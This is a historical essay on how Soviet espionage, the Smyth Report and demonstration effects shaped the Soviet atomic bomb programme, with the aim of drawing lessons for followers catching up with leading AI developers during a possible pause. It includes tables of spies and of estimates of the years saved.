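# Soviet Atomic Espionage, the Chinese Bomb and What They Suggest About Catching Up in AI

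## What a follower can take from a leader

The United States built the first atomic bombs in a secret programme, the Manhattan Project, and dropped two of them on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, using an American design that its spies had obtained. China tested its first in 1964, four years after its Soviet advisers left.

The Soviet programme, which had the leader's secrets, finished quickly, and the Chinese programme finished despite losing its outside help part-way. It is unclear how much either needed what it took from others, or whether knowing that a bomb was possible would have been nearly enough. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are now in a similar position, with a few companies in front and others some months behind. If the leaders paused, meaning that they deliberately halted or slowed work on more capable models,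 their rivals might stall because they had nothing to copy, or they might catch up and even take the lead. The outcome depends on what followers get from leaders, and the atomic programmes offer some evidence on this because historians have documented them in unusual detail.

### Two routes to a bomb

When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split and release more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. This chain reaction grows explosively in a lump above a certain size, called the critical mass. Early bomb-makers used two fuels, uranium-235 and plutonium-239, both of which are called fissile material.

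Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons and prevents the explosion. These two isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions, so no ordinary chemical process can separate them. Engineers have to use the difference in their mass, which is only about 1%, and repeat the separation many times in enormous plants. This work took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Once there is enough uranium-235, the weapon itself is fairly simple. An explosive charge fires one piece of uranium down a barrel into another.

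Plutonium is made in a reactor, where a controlled chain reaction in natural uranium turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium-239. A moderator, usually graphite or heavy water, slows the neutrons to keep the reaction going. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium, which is far cheaper than separating isotopes. But a plutonium bomb is harder to design than a uranium one. Some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron in the reactor and becomes plutonium-240, an impurity that sets off the bomb's chain reaction too early. A gun-type bomb would bring the pieces together too slowly and fizzle, so the designers needed implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. Even so, the American uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs.

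### Ideas and labour

Ord charted the prerequisites for a bomb, showing which were all required and which were alternatives. A bomb requires the basic concepts, a major political commitment and a development programme. The development programme requires either a uranium bomb or a plutonium bomb, each of which has its own prerequisites. Ord graded the prerequisites by difficulty, from steps that almost every major power could manage within a year to steps that took many years of world science or the largest industrial project ever undertaken.

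Another distinction applies across the grades. Some work depends on "insight", where a few talented people can make sudden progress, and some on "grind", where money and less skilled labour bring steady progress. Ord treats the two as ends of a continuum. The table applies them roughly to the main technical steps.

| Step | Mostly insight or grind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding fission | Insight | Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it; Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938 |
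| Chain reaction | Insight | Once the news of fission was out, three scientists saw the possibility independently within about a week |
| Use of fast neutrons in a uranium bomb | Insight | The American programme overlooked this for two years, until the British explained it |
| Reactor layout | Insight | German teams mostly stacked uranium in layers, and first tried the more efficient lattice in February 1945 |
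| Graphite as a moderator | Careful measurement | British and German scientists got a wrong result and gave graphite up |
| Uranium isotope separation | Grind | The United States ran several methods in parallel and later chained them together |
| Plutonium production | Both | New chemistry, on an industrial scale, behind remote controls; about 20% of the budget |
| Implosion | Insight and skill | Ord doubts that it would have worked in time without three particular experts |

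Several of the insights could be stated in a sentence. A follower who learned that a bomb needed fast neutrons, or that graphite worked as a moderator after all, could change plans immediately, but that knowledge would not help it build a separation plant. Still, cost is a poor measure of difficulty here. All the scientific work made up about 8% of the cost, yet no government could have hired many more first-rate physicists during the war, however much it paid.

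Scientists could also misjudge which steps were hard. The physicist Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bombs there would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, according to an article in The Independent by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi.

### Six kinds of help

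A follower can get a demonstration, a published outline, a design, a physical sample, trained people, or equipment and material. One delivery often includes several of these.

A demonstration publicly proves that something is possible but doesn't show how to do it. A published outline also identifies the routes that worked. The atomic example is *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth (1945), which the government released three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It covered isotope separation, reactors and the making of plutonium, but left out implosion. Smyth acknowledged in the preface that secrecy had forced many omissions. Even an omission can be informative. According to Ord, the first printing had a sentence on reactor poisoning, the build-up of by-products that absorb neutrons and suppress the reaction. The editors cut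 that sentence from the second printing, and Soviet readers who compared the two line by line noticed it was missing.

A design is explicit information that the leader keeps secret, such as dimensions, materials and the order of assembly. A follower who obtains it doesn't have to search for a design and also knows when to stop looking for a better one. A physical sample lets scientists measure a substance before their own plants have produced any. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, gave Soviet agents small samples of uranium-235 and of uranium-233, another fissile isotope.

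Trained people bring skills that documents leave out. The chemist Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down, because "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) describes it as "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams" and argues that weapons design depends on it. The cyclotron, an early particle accelerator from Berkeley, is an example from ordinary science. Its inventors published many papers about it, but other laboratories often failed to build one without a Berkeley student on site. Merle Tuve, among the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, hired a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success.

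Michael Aaron Dennis, who gives that example in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, concludes that a weapons programme without tacit knowledge fails more often early on, spends more on trial and error and takes longer, but does not necessarily stop. Skill also does not stay tacit for ever. Copying DNA with the polymerase chain reaction once needed a technician with "golden hands" in every laboratory, but now laboratories buy a machine. Dennis also compares the British and Soviet bomb programmes. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, afterwards worked on the British bomb. Britain therefore had Fuchs in person, while the Soviets had only the documents, and both ran into trouble when they tried to reproduce the American weapon. Having Fuchs evidently did not make the job easy, though he knew only a part of what thousands of people had learned.

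Equipment and material can matter as much as any of this. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet programme's scientific head, estimated that uranium Soviet troops found in defeated Germany brought forward the start of the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year, as Ord notes. A chemical works at Bitterfeld in eastern Germany was also sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of very pure calcium for extracting uranium metal. The United States was then producing 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005).

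### What a demonstration changes

The best-known claim about demonstrations comes from the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of a popular book from the early 1950s. Wiener compared scientists to codebreakers, who benefit most from knowing that a message is not gibberish. He argued that the existence of atomic explosives was likewise the "largest single item of information" that anyone could make public. In his view, a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". Wiener concluded that the one secret the United States might have kept was that the bomb could be built, and that after Hiroshima scientists anywhere in the world would need "merely a few years" to build their own.

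The fifty per cent is a figure of speech with no calculation behind it. The forecast was also too sweeping. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, although the time each took includes years before its government seriously tried. The argument is useful for explaining why the bomb's existence matters, and the explanation is clearer when the effects are considered one at a time.

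Knowing that a project is feasible probably has its largest effect on the decision to fund it. Before 1945 nobody knew even roughly what a bomb would cost. In 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin put the critical mass at 44 tons. Less than a year later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain and assuming nearly pure uranium-235, put it at "a pound or two". A British committee priced a separation plant at $20 million in 1941, and the American plants cost more than forty times that. Ord compares a government's position to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only a large enough bid wins anything. The knowledge that a bomb is feasible is "a single bit of information", but a government that has it is making a purchase rather than a bet that might win nothing. The United States spent only about $15 million in its three years of half-hearted support, and more than a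 hundred times as much in the next three.

Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) issued an edict, signed by Stalin, that put all work on uranium under a Special Committee with its own staff and bank account and forbade other bodies to interfere. The chairman was Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's security chief. The edict also put Beria in charge of organising foreign intelligence on the uranium industry and atomic bombs, so the American demonstration of the bomb made Soviet leaders want more secrets as well as more factories. Their response is weak evidence for what a demonstration can do by itself, since they already had reports from spies.

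A cleaner case comes from Farm Hall, the English country house where British officers held ten captured German physicists in 1945 and secretly recorded their conversations. When news of Hiroshima arrived, Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent of them, suggested that some American dilettante had been bluffing. Later that evening he conceded that he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to ask their government for 120,000 men. He also worked out for Otto Hahn that a bomb would need a lump of uranium-235 with a radius of 54 centimetres, weighing many tons. Eight days later he gave the others a lecture that had the outlines of a proper calculation. Bernstein and Cassidy, in *Bomb Apologetics*, find no convincing evidence that he had done such a calculation before.

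The new radius was 6.2 centimetres. Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, argue that Heisenberg could have derived the theory behind it from formulas in a report of 1939–40, and that the larger figure was a simplified illustration for Hahn, a chemist. On their reading, Hiroshima gave Heisenberg a reason to do the calculation but taught him very little physics. That would still be a considerable effect, since he had not produced such a theory in more than five years of war and needed about a week after the bombing.

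Confidence of this kind also changes the range of methods worth trying. Within hours the internees had named mass spectrographs, repeated gaseous diffusion and plutonium from a reactor, all of which the Manhattan Project had used. But they could not choose among them. Karl Wirtz bet on diffusion and thought the use of reactor products unlikely, three days before a plutonium bomb fell on Nagasaki. The physicists also knew more than the fact that a bomb had been dropped, because the BBC had broadcast an account of the Manhattan Project along with the news of the bombing.

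Wiener's view had a political setting. In *Why spy?* (2015), the historian Alex Wellerstein traces the argument that the bomb had only one secret to scientists who were resisting calls for tighter secrecy in the late 1940s. They assumed that secrecy was meant to preserve a permanent American monopoly, which the laws of nature would not allow. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and other well-informed officers wanted secrecy only to make rivals spend more and arrive later, because so much depended on industrial know-how that a newcomer would have to reinvent. Both positions can be right, but Groves's is more useful for a question about pauses and leads because it concerns how long a secret can delay a rival.

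### Years saved and the critical path

The natural measure of help is how many years sooner a programme succeeded than it would have without it. Nobody can observe when the programme would have succeeded without help, so every estimate rests on a reconstruction of what the follower would otherwise have done.

Such reconstructions go wrong most easily over the critical path, the chain of tasks whose total length sets the finishing date. Suppose a programme must produce fissile material, which takes five years, and design a weapon, which takes three, and can do both at once. It finishes when the slower task does:

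max(5, 3) = 5 years

Now suppose a spy delivers a design that cuts the design work from three years to one. The programme still finishes after max(5, 1) = 5 years, because production takes five years. If it instead receives uranium that cuts production from five years to two, it finishes after max(2, 3) = 3 years. This saves three years of production but only two years overall, because the design work now takes longest. With both kinds of help, the programme finishes after max(2, 1) = 2 years. The design saves no time by itself but saves a year when the programme also receives the uranium, so separate estimates of the time saved by each kind of help can't simply be added.

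But if a demonstration persuades a government to start both tasks a year sooner, the programme finishes a year sooner, whichever task is slower. Wiener's claim is more plausible as a point about when programmes start than about how fast scientists think.

In real programmes, though, staff who finish one task early can move to a slower one, and a trusted design may make managers confident enough to order a plant before their own tests are complete. Kurchatov's year was gained at the reactor, so it shortened the whole programme only if the reactor was on the critical path. It may well have been, since Wellerstein regards making fissile material as most of the work of building a nuclear weapon.

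### What training an AI model takes

Current AI models consist largely of a vast set of numbers, called weights, and training is the process of finding good values for them. Developers start with data, usually trillions of words of text along with computer code and images. A program gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and reward it for solving problems whose solutions a program or a person can check. All of this uses compute, the computing power of many thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months, and failed experiments use a great deal more. Developers also need methods, some public and some secret, for arranging the network, choosing which data to keep and deciding what to reward. Finally, they need people who can judge which experiments are worth the compute and why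 a training run has gone wrong, and much of that judgement is tacit.

Compute is the closest counterpart in AI to a uranium plant, because a follower can't get it from documents. Two other features of AI have no good counterpart in the atomic story. First, a model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies it can run the finished model on suitable hardware, whereas a country with a stolen bomb design still has to make the plutonium. Second, AI companies sell access to their best public models, so a follower can ask a leader's model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation.

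## The Soviet bomb and what the spies supplied

### Fission research before the war

Soviet physicists took up fission soon after its discovery, with no help from spies. In Leningrad, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich published papers in 1939 and 1940 on the conditions for a chain reaction in uranium. By 1941 they had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material, compared with Perrin's figure of 44 tons two years earlier. In *David Holloway's Interview*, recorded by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the historian explained that they worked from a paper Peierls had published openly. Peierls and Frisch used the same paper for their own secret estimate, and Peierls later recalled wondering whether to publish the paper. The German invasion of June 1941 stopped the Soviet work before Khariton and Zeldovich could publish their figure.

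Another Leningrad pair, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, found in 1940 that uranium nuclei occasionally split without a neutron to set them off. Kurchatov, who supervised them, insisted on a control experiment. They ran it at night in a Moscow metro station to rule out the influence of cosmic rays, according to Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*. This spontaneous fission became important later because it makes a simple plutonium bomb impossible.

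Few officials took an interest. In 1940 three researchers in Kharkov sent the defence commissariat a proposal for a uranium explosive, which had no effect, and Khariton later judged that their design had nothing to do with a real bomb. Shamberg (2001) notes in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* that most physicists thought practical use of atomic energy was at least 15 to 20 years away. It seems unlikely that Soviet physicists would have achieved a chain reaction before 1942 even without the war, though Petrzhak, looking back, thought they might have, and Kovalchuk and colleagues quote him with approval. When Kurchatov started his laboratory in 1943 he had 20 kilograms of uranium, and he soon told the government that he needed 100 tons.

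### Three years of reports and a small laboratory

After the invasion, the Leningrad institutes moved east and Kurchatov went to the Black Sea to protect warships from magnetic mines. In July 1941 a British committee, code-named MAUD, concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb and that Britain could have one in two or three years. A Soviet agent in London passed this on in September or October. Shamberg says the agent was Donald Maclean, while Holloway says it was John Cairncross. Both were Cambridge graduates whom Soviet intelligence had recruited in the 1930s. Cairncross is more likely, because he was private secretary to Lord Hankey, who chaired the meeting that the agent described.

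Soviet leaders did nothing with the report. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and a bomb that would take three years to build was not a priority. Beria also thought the information was too good to be true. A Soviet intelligence officer quoted in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) recalled that Beria suspected an enemy plan to lure the country into spending heavily on work "which had no future".

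Flerov, by then in the armed forces, noticed that American, British and German journals had stopped printing papers on fission. Without seeing any intelligence, he correctly concluded that this was not a coincidence, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb. Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific intelligence for the NKVD, Beria's security service, had noticed the same gap and asked his officers abroad to find out where the research was going on. Western censorship had kept the results from the Soviet Union, but it also alerted both men to the research.

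On 28 September 1942 the State Defense Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume the research and to report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. The intelligence reports had changed how the leadership saw its own physicists. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that nuclear science had an explicit practical purpose for the first time. Kurchatov took charge in early 1943, although he doubted that the work could affect the war. His new Laboratory No. 2 had a gram of radium, two lathes, 30,000 rubles and ten apartments. By April 1944 it employed 74 people, 25 of them scientists.

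The laboratory was still small a year later. Beria had taken over supervision of the project from the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in December 1944. In May 1945, Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for only about 400 more people. By then Soviet leaders had been reading about an Allied bomb for more than three years and knew that a test was close. The war in Europe was over, so the fighting there can't explain why they asked for so few people.

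A Soviet edict created the Special Committee within two weeks of Hiroshima. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, including about 200,000 who mined uranium in Eastern Europe and more than 200,000 in construction, according to official figures that Holloway gave the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Spies had already given the leadership nearly as much evidence that a bomb was feasible as Hiroshima did, but it took a public demonstration to persuade the leadership to pay. This was partly because a demonstration was harder to fake than a report, and partly because it showed what the bomb could do to a city and to Soviet influence after the war.

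### Who supplied what

The most important agent was Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain and become a British subject. He joined the British bomb project in 1941, went to the Soviet embassy of his own accord after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and refused payment. He later worked in New York and at Los Alamos, then returned to Britain in 1946 to work at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. The table lists what he and the other main agents delivered.

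| Agent | Position | Period | Main deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Civil servant in London | 1941 | The British finding that a bomb was feasible |
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in Britain, New York and Los Alamos | 1941–49 | Isotope separation by diffusion; the spontaneous fission problem in plutonium; a detailed description of the implosion bomb; early hydrogen bomb ideas |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | From late 1944 | A separate account of implosion |
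| David Greenglass | Machinist at Los Alamos | 1945 | Rough sketches connected with the implosion bomb |
| Alan Nunn May | Physicist in Canada | 1945 | Reports on reactor research; samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233 |
| George Koval | Army technician at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Dayton, Ohio | 1944–46 | Information on the plants, including production of polonium, which helped to start the bomb's chain reaction |
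| Oscar Seborer | Engineer at Los Alamos | 1944–46 | Information on the bomb's design, of which little is known in detail |

The list is probably still incomplete. Until 1995 the public knew of only two Soviet spies at Los Alamos, Fuchs and Greenglass (Klehr and Haynes, *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, 2019). Hall's name came out in the mid-1990s. Memoirs by Soviet intelligence officers had hinted at a further spy there, but according to Live Science those clues were disinformation meant to protect another agent. Klehr and Haynes identified the fourth spy, Seborer, in 2019 from declassified FBI files. His code name was Godsend, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). An informant had told the FBI about him in 1955, after he had moved to the Soviet Union.

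Los Alamos National Laboratory still regards Fuchs as by far the most damaging spy there, even when Seborer is counted. Unlike Greenglass, who made parts in a workshop and could describe what he saw, Fuchs had the advantage of working in the theoretical division and understood why the parts were shaped as they were.

Together the agents supplied about 10,000 pages, but a few pages on implosion mattered more than thousands on plants that the Soviet Union could not yet build.

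### Kurchatov's verdicts

Kurchatov first saw the intelligence in the autumn of 1942, in Russian translation, and some of his written assessments survive. In November he reported that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought, and that very good physicists had clearly written the British report. He told Molotov in 1943 that the material contained "exactly what we have been missing". He wrote to Mikhail Pervukhin, the official who oversaw the laboratory day to day, that the intelligence had supplied "very important guidelines for our research" and had let him bypass many laborious stages and learn of new methods. By mid-1943 he was assessing 237 documents on plutonium and enriched uranium.

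The most revealing of these papers is Kurchatov's letter to Beria of 29 September 1944, written after he had spent a month on 3,000 newly arrived pages. He wrote that scientists and engineers abroad had been concentrated on a scale unprecedented in the history of science, and had already achieved "the most priceless results", in the translation published as *Letter from Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*. He called the situation at home "completely unsatisfactory". He complained in particular about raw materials and isotope separation, and said that no one was properly in charge of the organisations that were supposed to help him.

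Kurchatov had a reason to praise the intelligence, because these letters went to the men who controlled his budget and impressive foreign progress was his best argument for increasing it. But he also changed his plans because of the intelligence, which is better evidence that he found it useful. He added gaseous diffusion, in which uranium gas seeps repeatedly through porous barriers, to a programme that had been looking at centrifuges, and he took up plutonium as a way to avoid isotope separation altogether. In both cases the spies had shown him which route another country was taking, but he still had to work out how to follow it.

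Khariton and the physicist Yurii Smirnov, whom Shamberg quotes, recalled that Kurchatov wondered from the start whether the spies' papers described real research or had been fabricated to mislead Soviet science.

### What the implosion design added

Before 1945 Soviet physicists knew that plutonium should work as a bomb fuel, but they had none to measure. Fuchs told them that plutonium-240 ruled out a gun-type plutonium bomb because its rate of spontaneous fission was too high. The Americans had discovered this only in 1944, using some of the first plutonium from a reactor. The Soviet physicists Flerov and Petrzhak had discovered spontaneous fission in uranium, but had no way to measure its rate in plutonium.

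Without Fuchs's warning, the Soviets might not have learned for some time that a plutonium gun would not work. Kurchatov's new cyclotron began to make traces of plutonium in September 1944, but those traces would have looked reassuring because a cyclotron produces very little plutonium-240, the isotope that rules out a gun design. The first Soviet reactor did not start until December 1946. Khariton's designers could well have spent 1946 on a plutonium gun and found out a year or more later that it was useless, so the warning was valuable even apart from the bomb design.

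Fuchs and Hall also told the Soviets about the alternative, implosion, and Fuchs later described the bomb's components and how they fitted together. With this description, the Soviets could skip the Los Alamos specialists' search among possible arrangements, but they still had to make explosives and detonators that performed as required.

A decree of June 1946 shows that the stolen papers were not enough to build a bomb from and that much work remained. The government had just set up a weapons laboratory at Sarov, about 400 kilometres from Moscow, with Khariton as chief designer. The decree gave him ten laboratories and divided the rest of the work among outside institutes, one for theory, another for explosives and firing systems, and others for fuses and mechanical design. It disguised the bomb as a "rocket engine", its explosives as "diesel fuel" and its detonators as "synchronous plugs".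 Each minister had to report progress every month.

Having the design from two people was almost as important as having it at all. Fuchs and Hall worked at the same laboratory, but neither knew the other was a spy, and they reported through different couriers. To mislead Beria with a false design, the Americans would have had to plant it with both men and keep the two versions consistent. Two reports also made it easier to catch honest mistakes, such as a figure one of them had misremembered.

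Agreement between the two spies' reports couldn't prove that the untested bomb would work, because both men would have passed on any error Los Alamos had made. The American test in July 1945 and the bombing of Nagasaki showed that the design worked. Most of the detailed papers reached Soviet scientists in the second half of 1945, so they could read them knowing this.

### Ideas without a source

Only a few people, including Kurchatov and Khariton, knew where the information came from. From September 1945 a special bureau under the intelligence officer General Pavel Sudoplatov translated and processed the papers and reported directly to Beria. Kurchatov read the results and had to get his physicists to act on them without revealing the source.

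He did this by proposing lines of research and raising ideas in seminars. The physicists tested his suggestions with their own calculations and experiments, according to Carnegie Quarterly. When he seemed to know an answer already, many of them assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem. He gained a great reputation for intuition.

This was a slow way to use a stolen document, because physicists had to repeat measurements they could have read, and couldn't ask what the Americans had tried first. But since the staff repeated the work without knowing the expected result, their findings were a fair check on whether the intelligence was genuine. Doing the work also gave them some of the tacit knowledge that no spy could have sent. Khariton and Smirnov wrote in the 1990s that confirming the American design took a large amount of experiment and calculation.

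The secrecy lasted until the Soviet Union collapsed. People who thought they had solved a problem themselves then made the painful discovery that Kurchatov had known the answer. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* describes a "bitter dispute" between scientists and the intelligence services over who had made the bomb. Sudoplatov and Kvasnikov said the spies deserved most of the credit. Khariton and Smirnov rejected that claim in *The Khariton version*.

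Both sides were defending their life's work. Khariton's testimony is more persuasive because he conceded the point most damaging to him. He told a newspaper in August 1992 that the first Soviet bomb was "a replica of the American" and denied only that a replica was easy to make.

### The Smyth Report and the stolen papers

Soviet scientists also had a published source, the Smyth Report of August 1945. A government choosing between plutonium and isotope separation could learn from it that both had worked on an industrial scale. The report omitted implosion and much else that an engineer would want, such as how to make the porous barriers for gaseous diffusion and many details of plutonium's chemistry and metallurgy.

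Groves approved the publication. He argued that an official account would show the project's thousands of scientists and engineers exactly what they could discuss, which would make it easier to keep the rest secret. The book left out the industrial know-how he most wanted to protect. His critics thought it still gave away the most expensive lesson. The United States had paid to try every route at once because it didn't know which would succeed, and now a rival could learn that from the book.

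The details were more useful to Kurchatov than the outline. By August 1945 he had known about graphite reactors, plutonium and diffusion for two years or more, so he could learn little about strategy from the Smyth Report. His physicists learned of the spontaneous fission problem and the implosion design only through spies. The critics' argument is much stronger for a country without a spy like Fuchs, which would have relied on the Smyth Report to choose its routes and would have had to discover implosion for itself.

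Kurchatov could give a Russian translation of the book to any engineer, which he could not do with the secret papers. It gave engineers some idea of what they were doing. Someone with orders to purify graphite or design a chemical plant could read in it that the Americans had done the same thing and that it had worked, without anyone having to mention a spy. The few people at the top who were guided by the stolen papers could also check them against the book's account of the main routes.

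### Copying the American bomb

Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to be quick. Their bomb was probably not identical to the original, since an exact copy would have cost more than a close one. The government also ordered a gun-type uranium bomb and would have tested it first if the enrichment plants had worked, but they produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

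American intelligence did not expect a Soviet bomb until 1953, but Kurchatov had promised one for 1947 and delivered it two years late. The decree of June 1946 called for experimental models of both bombs by September 1947. In February 1948 the government admitted that the designers had missed the deadline because of unforeseen scientific and engineering difficulties, and gave them until March 1949 for the plutonium version. The production reactor in the Urals started only in June 1948, after a long struggle to find enough uranium, and its operators then had to shut it down because of faults.

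Using a proven design removed one large uncertainty from the Soviet project. If the first test failed, the designers would have lost scarce plutonium and would not have known whether the fault lay in the design, the metal or the assembly. With the American design, they could at least rule out that the bomb was impossible in principle. Khariton and Smirnov later wrote that any other choice would have been "intolerable and simply flippant" given the tense relations with the United States.

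Fear was another reason to copy the American design. According to Shamberg, Stalin and his aides did not believe that Soviet scientists could produce an original design and wanted them to use the American one. Beria could not judge the physics and suspected that the physicists might fool him. When the experimental reactor started up, he asked how he could be sure that it was running. When Anatolii Aleksandrov showed him plutonium metal and pointed out that it was warm, Beria said that someone could have heated it. Veterans told a story that he had drawn up a list of punishments for failure, the worst being execution, and that the people facing the worst punishments would receive the highest honours if the test succeeded. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but the scientists who repeated the story evidently found it believable.

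The Soviets tested their bomb on a tower at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan at seven in the morning on 29 August 1949. It exploded with the force of about 22,000 tons of TNT, much like the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Beria then drove over to the physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov, who had been an official Soviet observer at the 1946 American tests in the Pacific, and asked whether this explosion had looked like those. A copy would have appealed to a man in Beria's position because he could compare it with the original.

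Khariton's designers already had a better bomb in mind by then. They tested it in September 1951, and it was lighter than their copy of the American bomb and nearly twice as powerful. The leadership had put the copy first because its first aim was to end the American monopoly, and a more advanced design might have taken longer or failed. The 1951 test shows that the designers understood the American design well enough to improve on it. It is weaker evidence that they could have built a bomb without that design, because they had studied it for several years before they tested their own.

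## How many years espionage saved the Soviet Union

Most people who have estimated how much time espionage saved think it brought the first Soviet test forward by one to three years. Their estimates are judgements rather than detailed reconstructions, and they don't all measure the effect of the same espionage.

Fuchs's arrest in February 1950 prompted the first estimates. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave his to a magazine that November, and a New Zealand newspaper, the Wanganui Chronicle, repeated it in *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950). *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), which the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wrote for the members of Congress who oversaw atomic energy, quoted several other estimates and added its own. Khariton gave his figure to the journalist Andrew Higgins about four decades later, in *Cambridge man who led the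 Russian race for the bomb*. The two historians' views come from Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) and Michael Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009).

| Who | When | Years saved | Whose help | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of Los Alamos | 1950–51 | Up to 1 | Fuchs | Personal judgement |
| Groves | 1950–51 | 1 | Fuchs alone | Personal judgement |
| William Laurence, science reporter for the New York Times | 1950–51 | 3 to 10 | Fuchs | "Conviction" |
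| Gordon Dean | November 1950 | 1 to 2 | Fuchs | Fuchs's knowledge of the whole bomb |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | April 1951 | At least 1.5 | Fuchs, Greenglass, Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo | What the same information would have saved the United States |
| Khariton | Early 1990s | 2 or 3 | The stolen American plans | Experience as chief designer |
| Holloway | 1994 | About 1.5 to 3 (a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without help) | Intelligence about the American bomb | The strength of Soviet physics, radiochemistry and engineering |
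| Gordin | 2009 | Perhaps none | Spies' data in general | The labour of checking the data |

### The estimates of 1950 and 1951

Dean pointed out that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make a bomb, and that Fuchs "knew all about it". That indicates how much Fuchs could have told the Soviets, but not how much they would soon have found out without him. Western governments knew very little about that. In June 1951 members of Parliament asked the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, for an official account of the espionage. According to Hansard (1951), the record of parliamentary debates, he replied that Britain could only imagine what atomic knowledge the Soviet Union had, "because we cannot know".

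The congressional staff did at least explain their figure. They thought that if the United States had known early in the war everything the Soviet Union had learned from spies by the end of 1945, the American project would have been at least 18 months further along by 1951. Their main example was the separation of uranium isotopes. The United States had built three plants, each using a different process, because it did not know which process was best. Gaseous diffusion, which Fuchs had worked on, turned out to be far better, so the Soviets could avoid the other two.

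This is a sensible way to measure the information's value to the Americans, but it doesn't work well for the Soviet test of 1949. That bomb contained plutonium, and Soviet enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Fuchs's data on diffusion may have helped the Soviets build up a stockpile sooner, which the committee also cared about, but it can't have brought the first test forward.

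The committee also counted Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had worked on reactors in Canada and fled east in September 1950. It had no proof he had passed on anything before he left. It assumed that the Soviets now knew whatever he knew, which was prudent for planning a war, but anything he told them after he arrived came a year after the test. The staff left out Hall, Koval and Seborer because it didn't know about them. Hall's report on implosion largely overlapped with Fuchs's, so adding him would probably change the estimate less than removing Pontecorvo.

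### Khariton's two or three years

Khariton, who had seen both the intelligence and the work that remained, told Higgins that the stolen plans "brought forward our explosion by two or three years". His group had been working on its own bomb in 1945 and was reluctant to drop it. Pyotr Kapitsa, the most eminent Soviet physicist, went further and complained to Stalin that November about the whole policy of imitation, writing that the American way was "very long and expensive".

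The Soviets tested their own design in September 1951, two years after the copy, and Khariton may have had that interval in mind. But it is a poor measure of how much time the copy saved. His designers might have finished their own bomb before 1951 if they hadn't had to build an American one first. They might also have taken longer, because they learned a good deal from building and testing the copy. They also had to wait for plutonium, which Khariton suggested was so scarce that the Soviet Union had no bombs at all between the two tests.

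Holloway, who knows the Soviet programme better than almost anyone outside it, gives a date of 1951 or 1952, which agrees with Khariton's figure. The agreement is weaker evidence than two independent calculations would be, because Holloway interviewed Khariton and presents the date as what "the best estimates suggest".

### Why a wrong forecast does not measure the spies' help

Another way to estimate the years saved is to subtract the date of the Soviet test from the date forecast beforehand. The forecasters didn't explicitly allow for espionage, so the difference might seem to show what it contributed. Laurence may have reasoned this way. In November 1948 he wrote that the United States had about four years left, which meant a Soviet bomb in 1952. After Fuchs's arrest he said that Fuchs had saved the Soviets at least three years, which also implies a bomb in 1952 or later without him. He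 seems to have kept his forecast and attributed the whole error to Fuchs.

Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, gathered many of the forecasts, and Steury traced those of the CIA.

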